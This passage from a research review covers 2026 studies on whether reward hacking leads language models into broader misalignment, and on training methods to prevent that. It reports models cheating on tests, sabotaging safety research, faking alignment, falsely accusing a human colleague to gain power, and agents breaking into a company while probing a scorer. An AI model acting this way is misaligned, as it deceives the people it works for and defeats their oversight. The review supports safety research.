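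*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that this misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but their other misbehaviour was inconsistent. In one test, an AI trading assistant can expand its own role by falsely accusing a human colleague of breaking a rule. Two versions of the smaller Olmo model, trained on documents about cheating and then with RL, did this in 65 and 39 per cent of trials, though they differed only in their random seed. For the larger Olmo model, the figures were 25 and 15 per cent. All four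 versions gave misaligned answers to a set of more general questions less than 4 per cent of the time. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports cheating without severe misbehaviour, so learning to cheat doesn't automatically lead to wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in a model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. They combined several behavioural tests into a misalignment score. Models that learned to cheat without any precaution scored between 0.25 and 0.36 over five runs. With an inoculation prompt, cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

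They also tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. Its answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, which was higher, and therefore worse, than all five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, each of the C(9, 4) = 126 ways to pick four of the nine scores would be equally likely, so the probability that the runs with the documents would have the four highest scores is 1/126, or 0.8 per cent.

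Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one. In a check, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical opinions led models to adopt those opinions once the models learned to cheat.

The success of inoculation prompts is good evidence that a model can learn a skill without the motives that often accompany it, because the models learned to cheat with or without the prompt. It also suggests that pretraining helps cause the misbehaviour. In human text, people who break the rules in one way often break them in others, so a model that learns to cheat may take on the other traits of people who cheat. If rewarding success were enough to make a model ruthless, a sentence in the prompt shouldn't prevent it. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, perhaps because their models had less misbehaviour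 to prevent.

### Training on stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from what people write about AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. For one, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI takes either the good or the bad option in a high-stakes choice.

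The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each with one good and one bad option. The table shows how often the models chose the bad one. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the second set.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
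| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The ordinary model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so it showed little preference for either option. The model with good examples did learn a preference, which remained after fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, it chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

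Adding good examples only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding about ten times as many throughout. After the later training, the bad-choice rate was 15.2 per cent with the late examples and 13.2 per cent with examples throughout. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the effect would last through RLVR.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports such a test. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of the same documents. They then fine-tuned it and used RLVR on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, good examples still led to better choices than bad ones, but the difference was smaller. In more realistic conversations, models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones behaved about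 equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in the stories behaves well.

During RLVR, the models' behaviour improved on every conversation test except one about blackmail. This is evidence against the idea that RLVR steadily makes models more ruthless, though the models might have behaved better because improved reasoning helped them recognise the tests.

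Documents may have a more lasting effect when later training builds on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. OpenAI's experiment had no alignment training after the documents, which may help explain its weaker results.

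In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL to teach good behaviour. They added a small amount of training on conversations, rewarding traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of RL without these conversations on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in other subjects.

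The model was also harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with prompts. It resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but the comparison model in that experiment had received no RL, so ordinary RL might explain some of the difference.

### Which view fits the results

These views don't predict particular numbers, so a result can only fit one of them better than another.

| View | Result that fits | Result that doesn't |
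|---|---|---|
| Training for success makes models ruthless (Byrnes) | Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved elsewhere | Behaviour in conversations mostly improved during RLVR |
| Goals come from the training that creates abilities (Larsen) | The effects of stories about AI faded after RLVR | A small amount of training on good traits changed behaviour widely |
| Goals come from training that resembles use | The stories helped most on questions like those in the stories | Health conversations improved behaviour in other subjects |
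| Skills and motives are separable | Inoculated models cheated without becoming broadly misaligned | Golechha and colleagues saw no benefit from inoculation |
| Pretraining dominates | The effects of the stories survived fine-tuning | The stories had no clear effect on agents after RLVR |

Byrnes deserves some credit for predicting, before Anthropic's study, that RLVR would make models more ruthless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main goal seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked. We can't tell from one incident which stage of training produced such a goal.

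To distinguish between the views, researchers could train copies of one base model, some with RLVR and others on worked solutions, until both groups did equally well on long tasks. People should write the solutions, because a model might pass on its own motives through them, even by subliminal learning. Half of each group would then get alignment training that resembled the final test, and the other half would get the same amount of a different kind of alignment training. The final test would consist of long tasks in which cheating or sabotage helped.

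Byrnes would expect the RLVR group to behave worse, while Larsen would expect its motives to depend more on what RLVR had rewarded. If the resemblance between alignment training and actual use matters most, the kind of alignment training should make the largest difference. If skills and motives are separable, good alignment training should work equally well in both groups. Repeating the experiment with a base model pretrained on different stories about AI would show how much pretraining still mattered.

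Byrnes has also listed results that would leave him "confused", though they might not change his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company used RLVR on a network with random weights and the result wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if RLVR turned a model's written reasoning into unreadable strings and the model still wasn't ruthless. And he might be confused if RL led to results that the base model had almost no chance (such as 10⁻¹⁰⁰) of producing under any method of sampling.

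The figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is hard to apply. A 1,000-token answer with an average loss of 0.3 per token has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, even when the base model itself wrote it. The relevant number is the total probability of all successful answers, which no one can calculate directly. Starting from random weights avoids this problem, but RLVR would first have to work without pretraining.
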